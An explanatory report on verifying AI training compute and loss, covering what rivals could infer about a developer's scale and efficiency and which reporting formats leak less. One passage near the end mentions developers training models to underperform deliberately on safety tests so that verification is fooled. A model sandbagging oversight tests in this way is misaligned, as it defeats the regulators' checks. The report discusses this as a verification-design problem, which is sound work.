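*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a comparison of modern Transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017. The Transformer's multiplier was 7.9 at a relatively high loss and 29 at a lower one. Most later improvements to the Transformer gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

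The choice of reference can therefore create or remove a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers by one fixed method. Its multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2, showing no progress, when measured against dense Transformers. If training compute grows at its historical rate of 4.1x a year, the LSTM-based multiplier more than doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. These figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

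A rival should therefore use a recent reference method, tested as close as possible to the developer's scale. The measured efficiency also depends on the level of performance at which the methods are compared. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of benchmark and target score could change the measured pace of progress by about a factor of ten.

### Gains with several possible causes

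The multiplier combines everything that makes training more productive. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated two of its components by training small models with every combination of model recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different training texts are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7.

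Together, those two gains are smaller than their product. The product is 44x, but changing data and recipe together gave 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. Several improvements to the model gave 7.9x together, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7x. A rival therefore can't work out a developer's multiplier by multiplying the published gains of the techniques the developer probably uses.

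The relative importance of data and architecture may be different for frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste, and that much architectural work matters because it keeps very large runs stable. A large run could fail without such work, even if it might barely raise a small model's multiplier.

With distillation, the multiplier depends on whether the verifier counts the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting only the student's compute gives a multiplier of roughly 33. Adding the teacher's compute raises the total to 103% of the original, which puts the multiplier slightly below 1. A verified total that covers only the final run would therefore make a developer with a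 large unreleased teacher look extremely efficient.

Post-training mainly affects multipliers based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models' gains on tests such as GPQA and MATH were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. A rival with both a loss and a score could compare the two multipliers to infer where a developer's advantage comes from. If the base model's loss gives a multiplier of 2 and the finished model's mathematics score gives 20, most of the advantage probably comes from post-training or from data aimed at mathematics. If both multipliers are high, better pretraining is more likely. Either result would narrow the possible explanations but wouldn't identify the data, architecture or training settings.

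Developers sometimes reveal the size of a gain while keeping its source secret. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its models' capabilities were improving faster than before, and attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers. It gave external reviewers more detail about those advances but withheld that detail from the public as "research-sensitive".

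## What a rival would learn beyond public information

Rivals already have some idea of a developer's scale and efficiency from its prices, benchmark scores, data centres and public remarks. They learn something from a verified number only if it changes that idea. The same compute total could reveal a lot about a secret model but almost nothing new about one whose developer has announced its size.

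### Measuring the change

Suppose a rival thinks that a model took about 10²⁶ FLOP to train and is 90% confident that this is right to within a factor of 10 either way. A verified loss then gives an independent estimate that is good to within a factor of 3. Because these errors multiply, it is easiest to work in powers of ten. The half-width of the first range is log₁₀ 10 = 1, and that of the second is log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48. If both errors are roughly bell-shaped on this scale, the half-width w of the combined range follows from

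1/w² = 1/w₁² + 1/w₂².

This gives w ≈ 0.43, a factor of 10^0.43 ≈ 2.7 either way. The logarithm of the new central estimate is the average of the logarithms of the two old ones, each weighted by its 1/w². If the estimate from the loss were 10²⁵ FLOP, the rival's combined estimate would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The information gained, in bits, is

log₂(w₁/w) = log₂(1/0.43) ≈ 1.2.

One bit halves the width of the range on this scale. A total of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, correct to two significant figures, leaves an uncertainty of only about 2%, a gain of about 7 bits. Each further correct digit adds 3.3 bits, so the information gained from an exact total has no fixed limit. The later digits hardly matter for scale, but they could help the rival rule out possible architectures.

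The gain depends heavily on what the rival knew before:

| Range before | After an independent estimate good to 3x | Gain | After a total accurate to 30% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x either way | 1.8x | 0.2 bits | 1.3x | 1.5 bits |
| 10x either way | 2.7x | 1.2 bits | 1.3x | 3.1 bits |
| 30x either way | 2.8x | 1.7 bits | 1.3x | 3.7 bits |

These figures assume that the new evidence is independent of the old. A verified copy of an already published benchmark score would not be independent.

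A compute total also reveals information about the developer's efficiency. Suppose the rival can tell from public scores, to within 3x, how much compute a reference method would need, but knows the compute actually used only to within 10x. The ratio of the two, called the compute multiplier, is then uncertain by a factor of about 13. Publishing the total reduces that uncertainty to 3x, so the rival gains 1.2 bits about the developer's efficiency as well as several bits about its scale.

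### What outsiders can already estimate

Price and speed are the most accessible evidence about a deployed model's size. A model with fewer active parameters is usually faster and cheaper to run. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used price and speed to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

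Erdil modelled the cost of serving GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on chips rented at $3 an hour. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Assuming GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, he estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2. He guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15 per million output tokens.

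The method requires guessing the developer's profit margin. It also relies on a figure for GPT-4 that OpenAI declined to publish, and any error in that figure carries over to the estimate. Li's first set of knowledge-based estimates, which used other public evidence, gave a very different answer for GPT-4o of 720 billion parameters, with a 90% interval starting at 241 billion.

Token probabilities and response times, which commercial services often expose, also carry information about a model's architecture. In 2026, researchers used them to estimate the parameter counts of open models, with an error of about 53% for models above 3 billion. That is comparable to the factor of 2 that Erdil allowed.

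Some analysts combine many kinds of evidence. Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of more than 800 models, estimates model size from prices, benchmark scores, chip supply, customer demand and comparisons with open models. When he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, he means a range of roughly 1 to 3 trillion. In July 2025 he listed xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion parameters each. That November, by Thompson's account, xAI's chief executive said both were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

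The match is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how accurate such estimates usually are. Thompson chose the example himself, and because the two models share a base, it counts as one success rather than two. He also has private contacts at several laboratories, so his estimates don't show what a rival could infer from public evidence alone. It is also hard to judge whether different estimates are independent. Thompson cites Erdil's 200 billion as a check on his own figure for OpenAI's o1, but Erdil gave that number for GPT-4o.

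The episode shows that an executive's remark can reveal a parameter count more precisely than a rival could calculate it from a verified loss. But the remark is unverified, and the executive may have reasons to exaggerate.

For training compute, the most useful public evidence is hardware. The calculation is the same as for a limit on GPU-hours. For example, 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would deliver about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the rival knew only that the run took between 45 and 180 days and that the chips reached 30–50% of peak speed, the estimate would range from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is fairly narrow, but it assumes that the whole cluster was training a single model.

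Outsiders usually can't check that assumption. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can use satellite images and intelligence to track each other's investments in computing and power, but can't reliably find out in any detail what the computers are doing.

### What developers must tell the EU

The European Union already collects many of the numbers that a verification scheme might release. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, on request. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* specifies how precise the figures must be. The Code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

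| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being over 1 trillion | Same ranges |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not provided |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not provided |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Not provided |
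| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not provided |
| Compute for a sample task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not provided |

An estimate reported to two significant figures isn't necessarily that accurate. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) ask for an estimate that the developer, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30%. A rival who began with a range of 10x in either direction would gain about 3 bits from such an estimate, rather than 7.

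The total also covers more compute than the 6ND rule. For models that might exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for generating private synthetic data, even data the developer later threw away. It excludes compute for training a teacher model used in distillation, for failed experiments, and for safety tests.

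Suppose a developer trains a dense 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also uses a model with 500 billion active parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which takes 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reportable total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. Anyone who divided that total by six times the number of training tokens would estimate 183 billion parameters, nearly twice the true number. But leaving out the compute used to train the teacher model makes developers that rely on distillation look more efficient than they are.

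National authorities could use the coarser figures they receive to estimate training compute more precisely than the order of magnitude the form is supposed to give them. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an authority that knows the compute for a sample task can work out the number of active parameters. For a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, generating 100,000 tokens would take about 9.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by 200,000, twice the number of tokens, gives 49 billion active parameters. With the training data rounded to 30 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the 9.7 × 10²⁴ that the unrounded figures give.

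None of these figures goes to the public or to competitors. The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't require it. The law does require a public summary of the training content. The AI Act's *Article 78* requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. But it allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

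The AI Office has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A verified compute total would mostly give the AI Office more confidence in a figure it can already demand, but it would be new information to a rival company. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say regulators already require the number of layers, but the EU form has no field for it. The form asks only for general descriptions of the architecture and design, with recommended lengths of 20 and 100 words.

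### Unreleased models and checkpoints

Most public evidence about a model's training compute is available only when people can use the model. An unreleased model has no price, no measurable speed and usually no published scores, so a rival has to rely on the developer's hardware, its past models and whatever its staff let slip. If the rival's estimate from these sources is uncertain by 30x in either direction, learning the compute total to within 30% gives the rival 3.7 bits of information. The same total gives 1.5 bits for a deployed model whose compute the rival already knows to within 2x.

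A rival can learn something just from finding out that a run exists. If the rival thought there was a 10% chance that a developer was training a model of a certain size, learning that it is doing so provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, even without any figures for loss or compute.

A public counter would also reveal timing. Suppose a developer commits to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and after 30 days the counter stands at 3 × 10²⁵. At that pace, the run will reach its limit in another 70 days. A rival could use this to schedule its own release or rush a model to market first. With losses at successive checkpoints, it could also forecast how good the model will be.

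EU rules also cover models before release, but the information stays within the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer that can plan its compute in advance may therefore have to report a model months before release.

Much of this secrecy ends on release, when anyone can test the model and compare its price and speed with those of other models. From a verified number published during training, a rival may therefore learn the model's quality only a few months early. The rival could also use that number to estimate the model's total training compute, which might otherwise never have become public.

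### What a rival could do with the information

How much harm a leak causes depends on what the rival can do differently afterwards. The case for caution rests on the value of better methods. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat "algorithmic insights" as strategic assets. The term covers new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including training recipes, ways of curating data and methods for running finished models. A stolen training method could improve every model the rival builds afterwards, whereas a stolen set of weights gives it one model to use.

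Outsiders can also see some of these insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that outsiders might partly infer a new model's architecture from published benchmark results, or from its outputs and response times. Other insights, such as a subtle training trick, may leave no visible trace. A rival can more easily tell from scores and compute totals that a developer has found something valuable than work out what it is.

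Experts told the RAND researchers that the most transformative insights can be short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. If English text contains about 0.69 bits per byte, which corresponds to a loss of 1.9 nats per token, a 400-character explanation contains roughly 280 bits. A compute total correct to two significant figures gave our rival about 7 bits, enough to pick out one of 128 equally likely possibilities. The total can't describe an unfamiliar method, but it might help a rival choose between methods it has already thought of.

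Even so, learning a multiplier without the method behind it can change a rival's view of who is ahead. Suppose the rival has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and learns that another developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By compute alone, the rival is ahead by a factor of four. But if the other developer's multiplier is 5 relative to the rival's methods, its effective compute is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the rival is slightly behind.

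The rival can also convert the multiplier into time. If methods improve about threefold a year, a multiplier of 5 is a lead of about a year and a half. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's later best guess, the lead is about eight months.

A rival that saw a large multiplier would learn that a better method exists, which makes looking for one less risky. It might then move researchers and chips from larger training runs to experiments on data or architecture. Separate multipliers for the base and finished models would help it decide whether to focus on pretraining or post-training.

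The same information could help a state that can infiltrate only one company choose the one with the most valuable secrets, because a verified multiplier is better evidence than a company's own claims. The experts consulted for the RAND report rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to an actor without enough chips, data and engineers, but that actor could sell it to a stronger one.

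Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues are less concerned about verifying compute. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), they judge that developing methods to attest how much compute a training run used probably does not affect frontier capabilities. They conclude that verification is one of the more suitable areas for joint research between countries such as the United States and China.

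This doesn't contradict the RAND report, because the two address different risks. Bucknall and colleagues discuss whether rivals can safely work together on the methods, but not what the rivals might infer from the numbers those methods later release. They also warn that verification can expose sensitive information in other ways. For instance, an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may learn about its security systems.

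The numbers seem most dangerous to share with a rival that already has nearly everything it needs to catch up. A well-funded laboratory could act on a large multiplier within months, while a company without a large cluster could do little with it. The parties to a verification agreement are likely to be rivals that could use the numbers quickly.

### When knowing a rival's position changes the race

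Knowing who is ahead could also affect how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is best known for its result that more information can make a race more dangerous. A two-developer version of its model shows how this happens and when more information makes the race safer instead.

Each developer has a capability c, drawn at random from a fixed range, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety is the probability that the developer's system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety also slows the developer down, so the developer's progress is c − s. The developer with more progress wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. We first assume that losing to a safe winner is also worth 0.

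If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and each developer knows only its own, a developer does best by setting its safety at half its capability. A rival that follows this rule is equally likely to make any amount of progress from 0 to 1, so a developer with capability c and safety s beats it with probability c − s. The developer therefore maximizes s × (c − s), which gives s = c/2. The winner causes a disaster 33% of the time.

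Now suppose both capabilities are public. The weaker developer can give up safety altogether, so the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows. The average risk rises to 42%.

For any particular pair of developers, learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster. A leader with a capability of 1.5 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk. If it learns that its rival is at 0.5, it can choose complete safety. If it learns that its rival is at 1.3, it cuts safety to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

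The average effect depends on the assumptions:

| Range of capabilities | Value of losing to a safe winner | Risk when each knows only its own capability | Risk when both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, some leads are larger than complete safety requires, and the surplus can't make up for the danger of close races. In the second, no lead is large enough to be wasted, so publicity makes no difference on average. In the third, the weaker developer would rather lose to a safe winner than win with a dangerous system. A leader who knows the size of its lead can then take more care without provoking its rival to overtake. (The calculation assumes that it takes as much care as it can without doing so.)

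The model leaves out a good deal. Its developers can't buy more chips when they discover they are behind, and the first to finish takes everything. They also can't make agreements, which verification is meant to make possible. Harack and colleagues compare unverifiable agreements to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but neither can trust the other to do so.

The second row of the table shows how much developers could gain from an enforceable agreement. Without one, each developer wins half the time and causes a disaster in two thirds of its wins, so its expected payoff is 1/6. If both had to choose complete safety, the stronger developer would still win, and each would expect 1/2 before learning which was ahead. Once the positions are public, the weaker developer expects a payoff of zero with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign. The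 numbers that make an agreement enforceable could therefore make it harder to reach if the parties release them before settling its terms.

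## Reporting numbers that reveal less

Parties to an agreement can limit what they learn about each other by changing what the verifier publishes. For example, a system that checks training compute can keep the exact total internal and publish a much coarser result. The formats below differ in how much the verifier can check and how much a rival can infer.

| Published figure | What the verifier can still check | What a rival can still infer |
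|---|---|---|
| Statement that compute is below a limit | That limit | A maximum for compute |
| Wide range for compute | Any limit at the edge of a range | A maximum and a minimum |
| Loss rounded to two decimals | Limits that aren't close to the reported value | Compute to within 1.2x–1.8x, given an exact scaling law |
| Result relative to a baseline | Whether a model beats the baseline | Ratios, or absolute values if the baseline is known |
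| Loss on a private text | Any limit on that loss | Little, until older models provide a calibration |
| Safety score | Rules about that risk | General capability, roughly |
| Nothing beyond a verdict | Any rule | Whether the developer passed |

### Thresholds and ranges

If a rule caps training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, outsiders need to know only whether the total stayed below the cap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could report this. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would sign a receipt for the FLOP the chip contributed to a result. The processors would add up these receipts and certify that training the model took less than a given number of FLOP, without releasing the total.

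A rival learns little from a statement it expected. If it already thought there was a 90% chance that the total was below the cap, being told so gives it log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits of information. If it thought the chance was 50%, it gains 1 bit.

The zero-knowledge design with a public compute counter could also work this way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow a proof to show either that a quantity equals a published value or that it doesn't exceed one. A version that used only the second kind of proof could publish a hash of the running total instead of the total. Each proof would show that the hidden total had grown by the right amount and was still below the limit.

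This would still reveal some information, because the public record includes the number of steps and the training schedule. A run of 1 million steps, with batches of 8 to 32 million tokens, processes 8 to 32 trillion tokens, so a rival would know that D is within a factor of two of 16 trillion.

A statement about one model also doesn't show that the developer has no larger one. To prove there isn't one, Petrie and colleagues suggest accounting for everything the developer's chips did, until the total matches the capacity of its data centres. The published result could still be a single sentence, but a rival would learn something from it about all of the developer's projects.

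A range reveals more than a cap because it also sets a minimum. How much a verified range helps a rival depends on the rival's existing estimate. If public evidence puts a model's training compute between 2 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a verified range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ adds nothing. If the evidence puts it between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, the same range rules out the upper half of the estimate on a logarithmic scale.

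The parties should fix the edges of the ranges in advance. If a developer chose a range around its own total, such as 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, rivals could guess that the total was near the geometric mean, 6 × 10²⁵. The edges should also match any legal thresholds. A range of 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ would not show whether a model had exceeded the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Rounding a loss

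A loss given to two decimals can be off by up to 0.005. On the compute-optimal path of the refitted Chinchilla law, the resulting fold error in compute is about

[(L − E + 0.005) / (L − E)]^5.6.

For the Chinchilla model, whose reducible loss is 0.157, this factor is (0.162/0.157)^5.6 ≈ 1.2, and for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whose reducible loss is 0.047, it is (0.052/0.047)^5.6 ≈ 1.8. These figures assume the law is exact. A rival relying on published constants would face much larger errors from the law itself, so the rounding would hardly matter. Rounding would matter more to a frontier developer with a well-calibrated law of its own, but that developer could still estimate compute to within a factor of two.

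Rounding to one decimal hides far more. A reported loss of 1.9 could mean anything from 1.85 to 1.95, which corresponds to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the low end of the loss range and 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the high end. Those values run from nearly four times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra to well below the EU threshold. A verifier who saw only the rounded figure would learn almost as little as the rival. It is better to compare the exact loss with the limit inside the secure system and publish the verdict with the rounded value.

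Rounding the loss to two decimals hides little if the verifier also reports compute exactly. The rival then already knows the scale and needs the loss only to judge efficiency. In the earlier example, a loss of 1.880 reached with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a compute multiplier of 5. If the verifier reports the loss as 1.88, the true value lies between 1.875 and 1.885, and the multiplier is between about 3 and 8. The rival would still know that the developer's methods were several times as compute-efficient as the reference.

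### Results relative to a baseline

A verifier could instead publish how far a model's loss is below that of an agreed baseline model. This is enough to enforce a rule against training anything better than existing models. But if both the baseline and the test text are public, a rival can measure the baseline's loss and subtract the published difference to get the model's loss.

Reporting only the difference from another model's loss can even help the rival, because the subtraction cancels the irreducible loss, E, just as it does for two checkpoints of one run. *Predictable Scale* (2025) uses the same cancellation to fit scaling laws. A rival who learned that a model's loss was 0.110 below Chinchilla's, on text like DeepMind's, could subtract this from Chinchilla's predicted reducible loss of 0.157. The result, a reducible loss of 0.047, implies about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The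 rival would still need the scaling law's other constants, but not a separate measurement of E.

Developers sometimes give compute in relative terms too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models trained with a new recipe. The company concluded that it could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". This reveals an efficiency multiplier of more than 10 relative to Maverick, but not how large Muse Spark is or how much compute it took. A compute total would reveal scale but not efficiency, so the safer format depends on which of the two the developer more wants to keep secret.

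OpenAI hid both in the loss-prediction plot in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The horizontal axis shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 is at 1 and a model with a ten-thousandth of its compute is at 0.0001. The vertical axis shows loss on OpenAI's internal code, in bits per word. If C₀ is GPT-4's compute and x = C/C₀, the fitted curve L(C) = aC^b + c becomes

L = (aC₀^b) × x^b + c.

A reader can fit this curve to the plotted points and recover the floor c, the exponent b and the product aC₀^b, but the fit can't separate a from C₀. If GPT-4 had used ten times as much compute, with a recipe that needed ten times as much to reach any given loss, the plot would look the same, so a reader can't determine either the scale of the training run or the efficiency of the recipe from it.

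The curve still showed that OpenAI had predicted the final loss accurately, how quickly loss fell with compute, and how far GPT-4 was from the floor. Readers could also estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute would improve predictions on that code. A regulator could have used the curve to check OpenAI's claim that its models scaled predictably, but not to check compliance with a limit on compute.

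This protection would fail if a single absolute figure leaked. If readers learned that the model at 0.0001 took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, they would know that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. If OpenAI later published a new model's loss on the same code, readers could also estimate that model's compute as a multiple of GPT-4's, assuming OpenAI's methods had not changed.

### Test texts that rivals cannot see

The GPT-4 plot was also protected because nobody outside OpenAI had the code used to measure loss, so outsiders couldn't train small models, measure their losses on it and work out the value of a. A verifier could get the same protection by testing models on a secret text, which would also make it harder for a developer to train on the answers. In Petrie and colleagues' proposal, the hardware would hide the test from the developer and the model from the evaluator, and release only the result.

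Keeping the text secret hides a single model's scale well, since the same loss can imply very different scales on different texts. But the rival still knows roughly what shape the scaling law will have. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, including one dataset made up entirely of code, and found that the exponent linking the two reducible losses was between 0.88 and 1.13 for every pair. The scaling exponent for an unseen text is therefore probably within about 13% of the one the rival already knows.

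A rival can still estimate compute from losses on a secret text if the compute of a few older models is known. Suppose the text has a loss floor of 1.20, and that reducible loss on it falls with an exponent 10% larger than in the refitted Chinchilla law. Two older models, trained with a known 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, have losses of 1.350 and 1.289. A third model, trained with a secret 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has a loss of 1.248. A rival who has never seen the text can use the refitted law's exponent and the two older models to solve for the floor, getting 1.187. The rival would then estimate the third model's compute at 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of only 1.3.

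Rounding is much more effective here because it also spoils the calibration. If each of the three losses could be off by 0.005, the rival's estimate would range from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In a reciprocal agreement, the rival automatically gets calibration models, because the verifier tests the rival's own models on the same text and the rival knows how much compute they used. The rival can then estimate how much compute it would have needed to match the other developer's loss. To prevent this, the verifier could use a new text for every model, measure a few open models on each text as a reference, and keep those measurements secret.

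Private scales for benchmark scores have the same weakness. Anthropic uses an internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index that adds its own benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. But Anthropic's version uses data on roughly 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data. If Anthropic published its scores for several of these, outsiders could convert between the two scales.

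### Safety scores instead of general loss

Many rules address a particular danger, such as help with building weapons, and a verifier could enforce such a rule by testing only for that danger. The test score would reveal less than a general loss only if it were fairly independent of general capability, and many safety scores are not.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. It combined each of 26 chat models' scores on standard capability benchmarks into one general score, then compared the models' ranking by that score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, an "alignment" test of how well a model answers in conversation, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with general capability and 0.80 with training compute. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench measured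 general capability at least as well as a typical capability benchmark does.

If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary ones, a score with a correlation of r leaves √(1 − r²) of the original spread in the logarithm of compute. A correlation of 0.80 removes 40% of the spread, or about 0.7 bits of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.40, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, removes 8%, or about 0.1 bits. They found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, so a verifier should measure the correlation before choosing a test.

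Even a verified score on a narrow test, such as one of hacking skill, would give a rival a fair idea of the model's general level. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found that a single dimension describes the results of 39 benchmarks well.

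How the verifier scores the test also matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers to a difficult science test improved smoothly with loss on ordinary text, even though the model never did better than chance at choosing the right answer. If the verifier reported only the accuracy, a rival would learn that the model had failed the test but not how far its training had progressed, which the loss on the correct answers could reveal.

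The main drawback for the verifier is that developers can manipulate these numbers more easily. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to design tests that still work when developers train their models to underperform on them. A developer could train a model to do badly on a weapons test without making it much worse at other tasks, whereas deliberately raising its loss on ordinary text would probably make it a worse product.

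### Telling only the verifier

If developers report figures only to the verifier, it can check any rule while the public sees only a verdict. EU regulators already receive some figures on similar terms. Baker and colleagues would go further and keep the figures inside a secure cluster, where fixed tests or perhaps AI agents would check them. Human inspectors could also check them, but would pose a greater risk to confidentiality.

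The protection from telling only the verifier depends on who the verifier is. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks multilateral nuclear agreements, but the United States and the Soviet Union checked their bilateral ones themselves. If two states verified each other's AI training in that way, the verifier would be the rival, so each state would have to give it the same coarse figures as everyone else.

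At the other extreme, *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for verified training runs. Developers stream a record of a run to a trusted website, which checks it and displays information about the run. The site also looks up fingerprints of the training data in a central collection of known datasets, and shows what percentage of the text it has identified and where that text came from. This suits open research, but rivals would see part of the developer's data recipe, which they couldn't learn directly from a loss or a compute total.

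### Numbers released together

The parties have to judge releases as a set, since two figures that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret together. A compute total gives the size of a dense model when combined with a token count, and the developer's efficiency when combined with a loss. Rounding doesn't necessarily prevent this. For Llama 3.1 405B, compute and tokens rounded to two significant figures give an estimate of 396 billion parameters. Rounded to one significant figure, they still place the size between 233 and 500 billion.

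Repeated reports can narrow even wide ranges. Suppose a verifier places two of a developer's models in the range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer separately mentions that the newer one took five times as much compute. The older model must have used less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the newer one more than 5 × 10²⁵, which narrows each range from tenfold to twofold.

Rounded losses leak information in a similar way when a verifier reports them throughout training. When the published figure changes from 1.87 to 1.86, the true loss must be very close to 1.865. A rival who records several of these changes can fit a curve through them and estimate the final loss more precisely than the rounding was meant to allow.

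Adding random noise to a loss has the same weakness, because a rival can average the noise out over many reports unless the verifier reuses the same noise each time. Pass/fail answers also reveal more when combined. Five well-chosen thresholds would narrow a 100-fold range of compute to one about 15% wide.

The parties to an agreement should therefore list in advance everything the verifier will publish over a model's lifetime, and compare that list with what the developer discloses elsewhere. The verifier can't control prices, marketing claims or executives' remarks, so it needs to leave some margin for what they reveal.

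### When the rule needs the secret

Coarse reporting works best for a fixed limit, since the verifier can check the exact value privately and publish only whether it is within the limit. Other rules make the hidden quantity harder to conceal. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring safety tests at regular intervals of training compute. If a test were due every 10²⁵ FLOP and the verifier announced each result, a rival who had counted seven announcements would know that the run had passed 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Announcing all the results after training would avoid giving rivals a running count but would delay any public warning.

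A compute limit has a similar problem over time. As methods improve, developers can build more capable models without exceeding the limit, so the parties will have to lower it to maintain the same level of safety. To decide how far to lower it, the verifier needs to know how efficient the best developer has become, which is probably what that developer most wants to hide. Even if the verifier learns this in confidence, the new limit has to be public. If the limit fell from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this reason, every party could infer that someone now needs only a fifth of the compute for the same result.
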